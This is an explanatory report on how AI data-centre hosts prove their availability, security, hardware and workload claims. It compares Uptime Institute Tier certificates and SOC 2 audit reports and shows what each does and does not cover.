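# Assurance standards for the physical and operational security of facilities that host AI compute

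## Who hosts AI computing and what they are asked to prove

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors (accelerators, or AI chips), which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Some developers own both the building and the chips, as Google does at many of its sites, while many rent one or both. A compute host is any organisation that houses or operates AI chips for its own use or for others, from the owner of a building to a cloud provider. Customers, insurers and governments want to know how reliable a host's building is, how well its staff guard it and what its machines are doing, but they can seldom inspect the site themselves. Hosts therefore offer them assurance, which is evidence from a checker that lets a third party rely on a claim it cannot check itself. Most assurance comes as certificates and audit reports.

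Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is third with about 824 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene campus cost about $31.2 billion. Its chips have the computing power of roughly a million H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

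A host has to protect the AI models on its hardware as well as the hardware itself. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights take up terabytes, which is too much to memorise but little enough to copy.

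### The chain behind a training run

An AI model usually depends on several companies for its chips, buildings and land. At Abilene, the developer OpenAI supplies the workload, meaning the computation that runs on the chips, such as training a model or answering users. Oracle owns the chips and runs the cloud service through which OpenAI uses them, but it does not own the buildings. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, constructed eight of them and leases them to Oracle, according to the trade directory Baxtel. A press report that the blogger Siegler quotes names Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as the site's owners and gives the lease term as 15 years. Lancium's role is limited to the land and the power infrastructure, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025).

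Some people on site work for none of these companies directly. In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers at Abilene every day, when OpenAI's workloads were already running in the first building. It expected nearly 1,700 long-term jobs at the campus and a nearby expansion. Oracle does not name the companies that guard the gates or repair the racks in that fact sheet, and neither does Crusoe (2025) in its announcement that the campus was live.

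In general terms, control divides along the chain roughly as follows, though contracts vary.

| Link | Building | Servers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner or site developer | Land, grid connection | None | None |
| Colocation company or other building owner | Doors, guards, power, cooling | Can reach them physically, has no login | Building-management systems |
| Cloud provider | Its own locked halls, under the lease | Buys, installs, repairs and removes them | Firmware, network, storage, scheduling |
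| AI developer | Usually none | Uses them under contract | Training code, data, model weights |
| Contractors | Enter to guard, clean and maintain | Technicians handle them | Sometimes diagnostic access |

Colocation, in the second row, means renting space, power and cooling in a data centre to a tenant who brings its own servers.

Each contract in the chain also marks the limit of one party's control. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, operated 43 data centres in space that it leases or licenses. In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave warns investors that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". The company reviews its landlords' security measures but cannot ensure that they will suffice. On the customer side, about 67% of its 2025 revenue came from Microsoft, which is also a cloud provider, so there can be two cloud providers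 between the landlord and the developer. CoreWeave also rents out servers without a hypervisor, the layer of software that cloud providers commonly place between a customer and the machine, but it still monitors how the chips, network and storage behave. Such monitoring can show that a chip is busy, but it provides much less information about what the chip is computing.

A host may compete with the developers it serves. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1 in Tennessee, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Colossus 1 belongs to a rival developer. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI itself, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. For some other large sites, such as DayOne's at Nusajaya, Epoch AI's table lists no owner or user.

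Hosts and customers commonly divide security duties in writing, under a "shared responsibility model". In its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked the industry how to improve this model, how operators keep counterfeit components out of their buildings, and whether anything prevents them from auditing their equipment. The industry had about 5,000 data centres in the United States.

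### Four claims about one site

Hosts make four kinds of claim. An availability claim is that the facility stays up, with uninterrupted power and cooling. A controls claim is that people and controls behave as stated. A control is a measure, such as a badge check or an access review, that should prevent or detect a failure. A hardware claim is that the declared chips are present and unaltered. A workload claim is that the chips run only the declared workload.

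A hypothetical site shows how far apart these are. It has 10,000 accelerators, in 1,250 servers of eight. Morningstar reports that Colossus 1 has over 220,000 chips on 300 MW, and at that ratio the hypothetical site would need about 14 MW. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, lists a real site of about this size, an xAI installation in Atlanta with a peak power of 17.3 MW. At the hypothetical site, a colocation company runs the building, a cloud provider owns the servers, and a developer rents all of them and has declared that it uses them to answer its customers' queries.

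A facility's availability claim can be true while its controls claim is false. Over a year, the power might never fail and the cooling might cope with a heatwave, while contract guards let in technicians whose badges have expired. The uptime record would not show the guards' lapses.

A colocation company can keep its promise to check who enters and still miss the removal of a tenant's chips, because it never promised to count them. Even if expired badges stop working, every visitor signs in, and managers review the access list each quarter, a technician with a valid badge and work order could remove 100 servers containing 800 accelerators and ship them to an undisclosed buyer, while the cloud provider continues to declare 10,000 accelerators. Alteration would be even harder to notice. In a supply-chain attack, which IAPS counts among the neglected threats, someone tampers with equipment before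 installation, and the guards admit the crates because the paperwork is genuine.

A facility's claim about its hardware can be true while its claim about its workload is false. With the servers back in place, an inspector could match all 10,000 serial numbers and find the firmware genuine. The developer could still take 4,000 chips off its customers' queries for eight hours every night and train an undeclared model on them. Over ninety nights, this would use 2.88 million chip-hours, as much as the whole site delivers in twelve days.

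A workload claim can be true and still leave out some of the host's computing, because it covers only declared chips. If a host declares 10,000 chips and keeps another 2,000 in an undisclosed hall, the declared chips can all do exactly what the developer said while the others run undeclared work. A checker who cares about workloads therefore has to look for extra chips as well as missing ones.

Outside observers cannot settle much of this. Epoch's researchers work from satellite images, permits and company statements, and they report that their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, which is many times wider than the invented site's entire capacity. In March 2026 they judged that two buildings at Abilene that looked finished were not yet fully operating, partly because fewer cars were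 parked outside. When Oracle said in September that it had "delivered" six buildings, they assumed this meant the chips were installed and working. These inferences are reasonable for tracking an industry but would be weak evidence that a facility meets a licence condition.

### Standards, certifications, audit reports and inspections

People in the industry use "certified", "audited" and "compliant" loosely, and the documents they refer to differ in who did what. A standard is a published set of requirements, and its existence does not show that anyone has met them. The body that writes a standard pays for the work, from taxes if it is a government agency and from fees, sales or membership dues if it is private.

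A certification is a certifier's statement that a facility or management system meets a published standard. The best-known example for buildings is the Uptime Institute's Tier levels, which concern availability. The applicant normally pays the certifier.

A service-auditor report is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, and data-centre companies usually use the kind called SOC 2. The report on EdgeConneX (2025), a colocation company, begins with an assertion by the company's management, followed by the auditor's opinion and a description of the system. The auditor of Digital Realty, one of the landlords that Bisnow names for CoreWeave, examined whether the company's controls gave "reasonable assurance" that it had met its service commitments on security and availability. Those commitments are the company's own promises to its customers, so the audit tests whether it kept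 them.

The host commissions the service-auditor report and usually pays for it. The accounting firm BDO prepared its report on Telehouse (2026) for Telehouse's use, and lets others read it on conditions that they accept by doing so. An auditor has reason to please the client who chose it, but an accountant who signs a false opinion risks losing their licence and reputation, and a paid audit is better than the host's word alone. How much weight each point deserves depends on whether the reader suspects the host of carelessness or deceit.

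One host's report may also depend on another's. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers an organisation that evaluates AI models and rents its hosting from Amazon Web Services, which the auditor lists as a supplier. Auditors often treat such a supplier as a carve-out, which means they leave its controls out of the report and assume those controls work. A reader who wants to know about the building then needs the supplier's report, and perhaps one from the supplier's landlord.

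In a government inspection, officials examine a site under legal powers or as a condition of a licence. Taxpayers generally fund it, though the host provides staff time and may owe licence fees. The host does not choose the inspector, and it may lose its licence or its supply of chips if it refuses entry. A host with something to hide therefore has more to fear from an inspection than from the other three, but officials can find only problems that fall within their mandate and that they have the skill to recognise.

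### Five questions, and who is asking

Documents this different become comparable once a reader puts the same five questions to each:

1. What does the host claim?
2. Who checks the claim?
3. What evidence does the checker examine?
4. Which adversary does the checker assume?
5. How long does the finding stay valid?

The date or period that an assurance report covers is easy to neglect. BDO's report on Telehouse describes a single day, 28 February 2026, and its report on EdgeConneX covers the twelve months to the end of April 2025. An AI site can change a lot in a year. Epoch's estimate for Abilene rose from 103 MW in late September 2025 to 824 MW at the start of November 2026, an eightfold increase in about thirteen months. An auditor's finding about the first building's doors might still have held at the end of that period, but a chip count from the start would have been far out of date.

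Different parties ask hosts to prove different things. Customers who buy availability have signed multi-year contracts (CoreWeave's committed contracts average about five years), and they worry about outages caused by storms, worn-out equipment and staff mistakes. None of these causes involves deliberate deception, and the host also wants to avoid outages, so its maintenance records and test results are decent evidence.

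Export officials want to know whether chips that a company bought under licence are still at the declared address and held by the declared party. Because their adversary may be the host or its customer, the host's own records are weak evidence. A finding can also become outdated as soon as the chips are moved.

Those who defend model weights against theft also treat the host as an ally, but one that may be unable to stop the attacker. They assume the attacker is a foreign intelligence service with skilled hackers, bribed insiders and access to the supply chain. IAPS highlights weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for, and side-channel attacks, in which a thief infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. When its study appeared, there was no security standard specific to AI data centres. Drafts followed in 2026, including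 one for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale of protection for AI systems by the research organisation RAND. IAPS expects governments to use such a standard in procurement and export rules, and companies to use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

A safety auditor has the hardest task. This independent checker must establish what AI hardware a host has, what it is used for and how well it is secured. The auditor therefore needs the controls, hardware and workload claims together, and must consider that the host and developer may be working together to deceive the auditor. The weight-theft defender's advice can conflict with the audit, because every inspector with a badge and every monitoring cable that leaves the building gives a thief another route in. A host that takes theft seriously thus has an honest reason to refuse the access that a safety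 auditor would ask for.

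## Uptime Institute Tiers: what they certify about availability

Uptime Institute, a private company, introduced its four-level Tier scale for data centres in the mid-1990s. The scale ranks a site's power and cooling equipment by what happens to the computers when a piece of that equipment breaks or staff switch it off. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* reports more than 4,300 awards in over 120 countries.

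### The four Tiers

A Tier I site has basic capacity, which Uptime Institute (2021) describes as a dedicated space for computers, cooling that stays on after office hours, an engine generator for long power cuts, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A UPS is typically a bank of batteries that smooths the current and covers the short gap before the generator starts. The site has just enough equipment for its load, so staff must shut everything down for maintenance, and a breakdown can stop the computers.

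Tier II adds redundant components, such as a spare generator or cooling unit, that can take over if one breaks. The cooling units may still share one set of pipes, however, in which case a burst pipe would stop the computers.

Tier III sites are concurrently maintainable, meaning staff can take any component, pipe or cable out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. This requires a second path for power and cooling. Staff can move the load to the other path before draining a pipe, but they cannot do so in advance if the pipe bursts unexpectedly. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, notes that a Tier III design may still contain single points of failure, but that most data centres follow this standard.

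A Tier IV site is fault tolerant. Any single piece of equipment or distribution path can fail without warning and without affecting the computers. Tier IV also requires compartmentalisation, meaning that walls or distance separate the redundant systems so that one fire or leak does not reach them all.

Siemens, which sells data-centre equipment, summarises the requirements in terms of N, the number of units that the load needs.

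| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Tier IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units installed | N | N+1 | N+1 | Enough to leave N after any failure |
| Main power paths | One | One | One active, one alternate | Two active at once |
| Concurrently maintainable | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fault tolerant | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compartmentalised | No | No | No | Yes |

Every system at a site has to meet the standard for the site's Tier. A typical site has at least 20 major systems, according to *Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance*, a white paper by Turner, Seader and Brill that Uptime Institute issued between 2001 and 2005. The paper describes sites that reached Tier IV for electricity but only Tier III for cooling, because the designers had duplicated the electrical cables but overlooked the cooling pipes. Grid power does not count towards any Tier. Uptime Institute treats on-site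 generation as the only reliable source, since the owner of a data centre cannot control the utility.

### The uptime percentages

Vendors often quote an expected uptime for each Tier. HPE's *Data Center Tiers*, for instance, gives 99.982% for Tier III, or 1.6 hours of downtime a year, and 99.995% for Tier IV, or 26.3 minutes. The current standard contains no such figures. Uptime Institute removed all references to expected downtime in 2009, on the grounds that how staff run a site can matter a great deal, however good the design is.

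The percentages come from the twenty-year-old white paper, where Turner and colleagues presented them as measured results from real sites. Their table gives annual downtime of 28.8 hours for Tier I, 22.0 for Tier II, 1.6 for Tier III and 0.4 for Tier IV. They expected only the top 10% of Tier IV sites to achieve the Tier IV figure, which also assumed no more than one outage every five years. The paper's arithmetic does not quite work. It puts availability in the year of the outage at 99.954%, which implies about four hours of downtime. Spread over five years, that gives 99.991% availability, or roughly twice as much downtime as the 99.995% in the brochures.

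### What a spare unit achieves

A calculation shows why redundancy works so well against ordinary breakdowns. Suppose that a hall at the hypothetical 10,000-chip site needs four working cooling units and has exactly four. If each unit is out of action 1% of the time and the units fail independently, the probability that all four are working is 0.99^4, or 96.1%. The hall therefore lacks adequate cooling for about 345 hours a year.

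With a fifth unit, the hall stays cool if all five work or if exactly one fails, which can happen in five ways:

0.99^5 + 5 × 0.99^4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.951 + 0.048 = 0.999

Availability rises to 99.9%, and the shortfall drops to under nine hours a year. A sixth unit would cut it to about ten minutes.

A fire that closes the whole cooling plant for five weeks once every twenty years would add an average of 42 hours of shortfall a year, lowering availability with five units from 99.9% to 99.4%. The fire would account for more than four-fifths of the total shortfall of about 51 hours a year. A sixth unit in the same plant would hardly help, because the fire would disable it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The remedy is to separate the units, as Tier IV requires, so that a fire reaches only some of them.

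Separation works less well against people than against accidents. A fire in one plant room is unlikely to reach the second, but a saboteur with a badge for both rooms, or a hacker inside the control system that runs all the units, can disable everything. The fifth unit is so valuable because failures are assumed to be independent, and that assumption no longer holds when someone causes them deliberately.

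### Three certificates

Uptime is the only organisation that certifies sites against its Tiers. It sells advice to companies that design, build or operate data centres, but does none of these things itself. It offers three certificates, for the design documents, the constructed facility and the way staff run it.

For the design certificate, consultants review the complete set of drawings and discuss changes with the applicant until the design complies. They don't have to visit the site, and the building may not exist yet. Under Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, the certificate expires after two years. If construction runs late, the applicant can request an extension by showing that the project is still feasible, for example with signed construction contracts or proof of equipment delivery.

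The certificate for the constructed facility requires much more physical evidence. Consultants compare the installed equipment with the drawings and watch staff demonstrate that the systems perform as the Tier requires. Uptime Institute says it examines every system, down to valve positions and panel feeds, whereas some other assessors check a sample. The visit ends with what the company calls a "pull the plug" test. According to Uptime Institute's account, the demonstrations at LuxConnect, a state-owned data-centre company in Luxembourg, took a week. Staff saw how the electrical and cooling systems reacted to different failures, and the consultants found two minor problems, which LuxConnect fixed within the week.

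A facility certificate has no expiry date and remains valid until someone modifies the facility, for example by changing its capacity or power paths. Uptime may revoke an award if a site review or other compelling evidence reveals such a change, but the terms include no scheduled return visit, so Uptime relies heavily on the host to report its own modifications.

The certificate also applies only to the phase, room or module it names. LuxConnect has Tier II and Tier IV rooms on the same floor of one building. The cheaper Tier II rooms are mostly for gaming companies, and the Tier IV rooms are for customers such as banks. At an AI campus that adds buildings as fast as the one in Abilene, a certificate for the first building would soon cover only a small part of the site.

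The third certificate, for operational sustainability, concerns the staff. According to Uptime Institute's *Operations*, a site must already hold the first two certificates to qualify. Consultants visit the site to assess staffing, training, maintenance and planning, then add a grade to the Tier, as in "Tier III Gold". Gold lasts three years, Silver two and Bronze one. Sites without a facility certificate can apply for a separate operations award, which lasts two years.

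This certificate addresses human error, which Uptime considers the main cause of outages. In 2021 the company attributed more than 70% of downtime to it, and more than 75% of the nearly 1,000 operators it surveyed said their latest outage had been preventable. By "human error" Uptime means decisions by managers as well as slips by technicians. A well-designed site can still have outages if its managers hire too few people or postpone maintenance. Some customers therefore insist on all three certificates. For example, when the government of New South Wales consolidated more than 130 data centres into two, its contract with the operator Metronode required Tier III for design and construction and Gold for operations.

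### Why a design certificate says little about the building

The design certificate is the easiest to misuse, because a host can obtain a Tier IV certificate for its drawings and then build something cheaper. In March 2015 the trade site Data Center Knowledge reported a complaint alleging that ViaWest, a data-centre company, had advertised its Las Vegas site as Tier IV without having built it to that standard. The Nevada attorney general's office asked ViaWest to respond. Uptime declined to comment on the case, but *Data center design goals and certification of proven achievement are not the same* (Stansberry, 2015) includes its reply to questions about it. In that reply, Uptime's chief operating officer wrote that mismatches between design certificates and installed equipment had been "recklessly misleading", and gave them as the reason design certificates had begun to expire.

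Later that year Uptime also decided that commercial data centres in North America would receive only a letter for their designs, and could not display the certificate or appear on Uptime's website until they had certified the building as well. DatacenterDynamics' *Uptime stamps on abuse of design certification* reported the change as a response to providers who displayed Tier III design certificates for buildings of a lower standard. The rule does not apply to companies that run data centres for themselves, or to sites in other regions. Uptime Institute's contract terms, *Schedule I-TC* (2021), state that a design award "makes no assurances as to the infrastructure installed".

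Honest builders also depart from their drawings. Uptime says contractors execute more than 85% of designs incorrectly. That figure deserves some caution, because the company sells the inspections that find these errors and doesn't explain how it counted them or how serious they had to be. But a project may involve fifty trades working under pressure to cut costs, so some mistakes are very likely.

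Under the same contract terms, Uptime does not warrant that a facility will run without interruption, even if it holds the full set of certificates. The terms limit Uptime's liability to the fees the client paid and require the client to defend Uptime against claims arising from the facility's construction or operation. A tenant whose servers overheat in a certified building would therefore have to seek compensation under its own contract with the host.

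### Where security and location come in

Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010), the first edition of the standard for operations, lists security among the subjects that it does not address, and leaves them to management, internal auditors and regulators. However, its table on building features contains a short entry headed "Security and Access". Uptime Institute also lists "Physical Security" and "Site Location" among the components that it evaluates, which could give the impression that a Tier certificate covers protection against intruders.

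That entry covers controlled access to the site, the building, and the computer rooms and support spaces, along with periodic review of who has access. The standard lists these with adequate storage space and distance from neighbouring buildings as features that can affect whether the site meets its availability objectives. Access matters here because an intruder might shut down equipment. The standard does not specify how long a door should resist an attacker or whether the site should test its guards with staged intrusions.

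The assessment rates a site's location against a table of hazards. The 2010 edition assigns higher risk to a site inside a 100-year flood plain, in a strong earthquake zone, near an active volcano, or within three miles of an active runway. A neighbouring chemical plant or fireworks factory also raises the risk, as does a transport corridor less than a mile away. For a Tier IV site built after January 2013 in a 100-year flood zone or an active volcanic area, the operations grade drops by one level, from Gold to Silver or from Silver to Bronze. The man-made disasters in the table are accidents at neighbouring sites or on transport routes, and the table does not list sabotage or military attack.

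The same edition includes a process for managing the installation and removal of computer equipment. It appears in the part on space, power and cooling and is meant to help staff keep track of spare capacity. If a technician removed 100 servers from the hypothetical site, the remaining ones would have more power and cooling available, and the theft of every chip in the building would not violate the definition of Tier IV.

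### Other standards for the same buildings

ANSI/TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), is the main American alternative. According to the hosting company Internetport, the standard rates sites from 1 to 4 using the same four descriptions as Uptime, which is one reason people confuse the two. The Arabic numeral in "Tier 3" may also mean that the host has rated itself.

TIA-942 covers more of the building than Uptime's Tiers do. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* lists telecommunications, fire protection, physical security, monitoring and surveillance as well as power and cooling. TIA published an addendum to the standard on AI data centres in 2026. A TIA-942 rating is not evidence that a site's servers are genuine, because TIA directs operators to a separate standard, SCS 9001, for supply-chain risks such as components of unknown origin.

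Europe has EN 50600, which formed the basis for the international series ISO/IEC 22237. Both grade availability and protection separately. For access, they divide a site into areas of four protection classes:

- Class 1 areas are public or semi-public.
- Class 2 areas are open to all authorised staff and visitors.
- Class 3 areas are open only to specified staff and visitors.
- Class 4 areas are open only to specified staff who have an identified need to be there.

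A lobby might be Class 1 and a server hall Class 4. Anyone not authorized to enter a restricted area needs an escort. The standards also grade protection against fire and other environmental hazards.

These physical-security classes come closer to a security standard than anything in the Tiers, because they specify who may enter each room, but their purpose is still uptime. BSI's *Information technology data centre facilities and infrastructures building construction*, the British edition of one part of the international series, ties the classes to construction "in support of availability". Governments' rules for building secure rooms, by contrast, start from the threat of a spy trying to get in. A Class 4 hall would keep out a curious employee from another department, but a technician with a valid badge and a work order is allowed in, and the class does not require anyone to count the servers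 the technician removes.

Some hosts write their own standards. Switch, an American data-centre company, advertises "Tier 5 Platinum" sites, whose criteria include physical security and regional disaster risks. Switch acknowledges that Uptime certifies no Tier V. The criteria may well be demanding, but Switch wrote them and also sells the space.

### Hosts that skip certification

A site can be reliable without a certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has chosen not to seek one. In its *Uptime Institute Tiers*, AWS explains that it wants more flexibility to expand and improve performance. It says its data centres "generally" meet the requirement of concurrent maintainability, and claims to exceed it by tracking things that the Tiers omit. Customers have to trust AWS's account or look for evidence elsewhere, such as in a SOC 2 report that covers availability.

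AWS has a better argument in its use of several sites. It groups its data centres into physically separate Availability Zones with independent infrastructure, and customers can run an application in more than one zone. If a fire destroys a building, the application switches to another zone. Using several zones protects against common-cause failures that a spare cooling unit cannot handle, and AWS says customers who design their applications this way can achieve service availability of 99.99% or more. A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the second zone may not have that many idle.

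Training tolerates interruptions well because developers regularly save the state of a run as a checkpoint and restart from the latest one after a power cut. With hourly checkpoints, an outage sets a run back by half an hour of work on average, plus the time that the site is down. Restarting later does not help a site that answers users' queries, because its users want answers immediately.

The old white paper's figures give a rough estimate of what redundancy is worth to a training site. The paper put construction costs at $10,000 per kilowatt for Tier I and $22,000 for Tier IV. For a 14 MW site like the hypothetical one, the difference is $168 million. The Tier IV building would run 28.4 more hours a year, or 284,000 chip-hours across 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is worth about $850,000 a year. The construction prices are two decades old, and the estimate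 ignores restart time and any equipment that a sudden shutdown might damage. But the extra spending would take nearly 200 years to pay for itself. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, a developer that only trains models would have good reason to buy less redundancy.

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its large Fairwater data centre in Atlanta would do without on-site generators, UPS systems and dual power feeds for its AI chips. It said that the local grid was dependable enough and that leaving out the equipment saved money and time. The power supply for those chips would not qualify even for Tier I, because Uptime does not accept the grid as a reliable source. Microsoft's explanation was about electricity, so it is weak evidence that developers in general skimp on redundancy because they can restart jobs from checkpoints. It does show that a company can spend billions on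 an AI site and choose a design that the Tier system would place at the bottom. A government that used Tier levels to judge how well AI sites were protected could rank a small bank's data centre above a site that holds some of the world's most valuable model weights.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion UPS batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at a data centre in Daejeon that housed many of the South Korean government's computer systems. Officials reported that the fire directly hit 96 systems and that 647 went offline in total, most of them because staff shut them down as a precaution. Recovery took weeks. G-Drive, a storage service for civil servants, lost 858 terabytes of data, which had no backup elsewhere.

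The fire is a useful test of the Tier definitions, whether or not a site like Daejeon holds a certificate. Tier III would have offered little protection. It requires that staff be able to work on one set of batteries while the computers run on another, but it assumes that the work goes to plan. Tier IV's separate compartments should have kept the fire away from the second power path, but the computers might still have shut down, since Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a fire alarm or an emergency power-off can stop a Tier IV site.

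An operations assessment would have come closest to examining the cause. The 2010 edition of the standard includes fully scripted maintenance procedures, training for outside contractors and a review of the risks of planned changes. Assessors who looked closely at those might have noticed a dangerous plan for moving batteries, if it existed when they visited. Visits can be up to three years apart for a site with a Gold award.

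A Tier certificate would not have prevented the loss of the G-Drive files, because the Tiers concern the power and cooling of one site and do not require a copy of the data at another. The equivalent loss for an AI developer would be its model checkpoints. Storing copies at a second site would protect them from a fire at the first, but anyone trying to steal the model could then break into either site.

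## SOC 2 reports: what the auditor of a data-centre company tests

Tier certificates cover power and cooling, so a customer who wants to know who can enter a data centre usually asks its operator for a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the name the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) gives to a family of service-auditor reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements, such as those at a payroll company. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the company wishes, availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects but leaves out the details of the auditor's tests, so the company can show it to anyone.

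Two SOC 2 reports on colocation companies show how the audit works. EdgeConneX's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), by the accounting firm A-LIGN, covers 54 data centres in 37 cities over the year to 30 April 2025. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, by Schellman, covers 18 buildings in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf during 2023. Both companies asked their auditors to examine security and availability.

### The parts of a report

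EdgeConneX's report begins with a one-page assertion, signed by the chief operating officer, that to the best of the company's "knowledge and belief" the description of its system is accurate and its controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the year. Digital Realty's management defines the same phrase as only what its senior vice president of global operations actually knew on the day of the assertion. The assertion would therefore still be true if guards at one of the 18 buildings had ignored a rule and that person had not heard about it.

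The auditor's opinion addresses the same three points. A-LIGN and Schellman both offer "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and both judge the controls "in all material respects", so minor lapses do not count against the company. Both opinions are favourable. An auditor who finds serious failures can instead issue a qualified opinion, naming the problem, or an adverse one, rejecting the company's claims. A host with an adverse opinion could truthfully say that it "has a SOC 2 report", so customers have to read the opinion to learn the result.

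Management also writes the description of the system, which lists the buildings, equipment, staff and services that the audit covers. Digital Realty's German report includes only five services: suites or cabinets, physical security, power, climate control, and fire protection. It excludes cross-connects, the cables that link one customer's equipment to another's. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* for 2019, on a site in Clifton, New Jersey, includes cross-connects and "remote hands", a service in which the host's technicians handle customers' equipment on request. Because the reports cover different sites, they don't show that the company narrowed its scope to avoid scrutiny. But a customer in Frankfurt could easily assume that the auditor had examined remote hands, which brings the host's staff into contact with customers' servers.

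The longest part of the report contains the tests. In EdgeConneX's case they fill sixty pages, in four columns that give the criterion, the company's controls, the auditor's test of each control, and the result. The criteria come from the AICPA's trust services criteria, and each describes an outcome the company should achieve. The security criteria fall into nine groups, numbered CC1 to CC9. The first five follow COSO, a widely used framework for internal control, and concern general management, such as codes of conduct, board oversight and risk assessment. Only one criterion, CC6.4, covers access to the building, and its tests come after many pages on general management.

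### Type 1 and Type 2

EdgeConneX and Digital Realty obtained Type 2 reports, for which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period. A Type 1 report, such as METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), covers only the design of the controls on a single day. METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, described the platform on which it evaluates AI models. The firm Insight Assurance then judged whether METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, and signed its report on 16 December.

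Insight Assurance's conclusion about the design holds only "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". A Type 2 auditor would test that condition. If a company's rule is to cancel a badge when its holder leaves, the auditor for a Type 1 report reads the rule and considers whether it would work if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also uses the records of people who left during the year to compare their last day with the date their badge stopped working.

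A new building has no such records, so a Type 1 report may be all that its owner can offer. A Type 2 report can also cover sites that opened partway through its period. EdgeConneX opened its third data centre in Israel on 1 January 2025, so A-LIGN's year-long period includes only four months of that building's operation. On a campus growing as quickly as OpenAI's in Abilene, many of the halls in a Type 2 report might have been open for only part of the period.

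### Why the host writes its own controls

In both types of report, management decides which controls the auditor will test, for two good reasons. The AICPA's criteria have to suit a payroll service, a hospital's software supplier and a data centre, so they cannot specify locks or cameras. The auditor also has to stay independent, so professional rules forbid an accountant from designing a host's controls and then judging whether they are adequate.

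Management writes the controls, but the auditor must agree that they are suitable for meeting the criteria. Two companies can still satisfy the same criterion with quite different controls. CC6.4, for example, requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities and sensitive places, such as backup storage, to authorised personnel. EdgeConneX lists fourteen controls under it and Digital Realty lists seven.

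| Subject | EdgeConneX | Digital Realty |
|---|---|---|
| Access of staff who leave | Ends as part of the termination procedure, no deadline given | Ends within one business day of notification |
| Review of who has access | At least every quarter | At least every year |
| Camera footage | Company keeps it, no period given | At least 90 days, or the maximum under local law |
| Visitors | An employee must escort them | Escort "as needed" |

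Each company is stricter on some points, and the details a company leaves out of a control can also matter. EdgeConneX's description of its buildings mentions more than 90 days of video storage, but the control that A-LIGN tested specifies no retention period. EdgeConneX would still have met the control as written if its cameras had kept footage for only two weeks.

Digital Realty's one-day deadline has a different weakness, because it runs from when the personnel department sends its notification. If a manager reported a resignation a month late, the security team could cancel the badge the day after the notification and still pass the test.

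### Testing who can enter

A-LIGN describes four ways of testing a control: asking staff about it, watching them carry it out, inspecting records, and performing the control independently. Asking gives the weakest evidence, so A-LIGN usually combines it with another method. To test the mantraps, small entrance chambers that stop one person from following another through a door, it questioned the compliance manager and then watched people use them. To test whether contractors' personal identification numbers (PINs) expire, it also inspected a sample of access requests.

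None of the tests under CC6.4 at either company is of the fourth kind. The auditors did not type an expired PIN into a keypad or try to talk their way past a guard. They checked that each company had set up its access system and was using it, which is reasonable for an audit but does not show how well the system would stop a determined intruder.

A-LIGN found no exceptions when it tested the rule on departing staff, but the rule was never applied during the audit period. A-LIGN questioned the compliance manager about it and read the company's access standard. It then set out to examine a sample of terminated employees, but reported that nobody with PIN access had been terminated in the twelve months at any of the 54 data centres. This does not count against the company, but a customer who reads only the opinion would see that the controls "operated effectively" and would not know that this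 one had never operated.

Schellman sampled employees and contractors who had left Digital Realty and found that security staff had ended each person's access within one business day of notification. It also observed the access systems "at each data center facility". A-LIGN does not say in its CC6.4 tests how many EdgeConneX sites its staff visited, which may matter to a customer with servers at a particular site, such as Jakarta.

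Schellman recorded "No exceptions noted" for every test in its report. In the same column, an auditor who found an exception might write that two of 25 people who left could still enter the building a week later. The auditor would then consider whether another control made up for the lapse, such as a quarterly review that caught both badges. If it did, the opinion could remain favourable, and the exception would appear only in the tables near the back of the report.

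### Testing availability

Three additional criteria cover availability, specifically capacity (A1.1), protection of the site and its data (A1.2), and tests of the recovery plan (A1.3). They do not require a particular level of uptime. EdgeConneX's report states that the availability objective "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level", so the auditor holds the company to what it has promised its customers.

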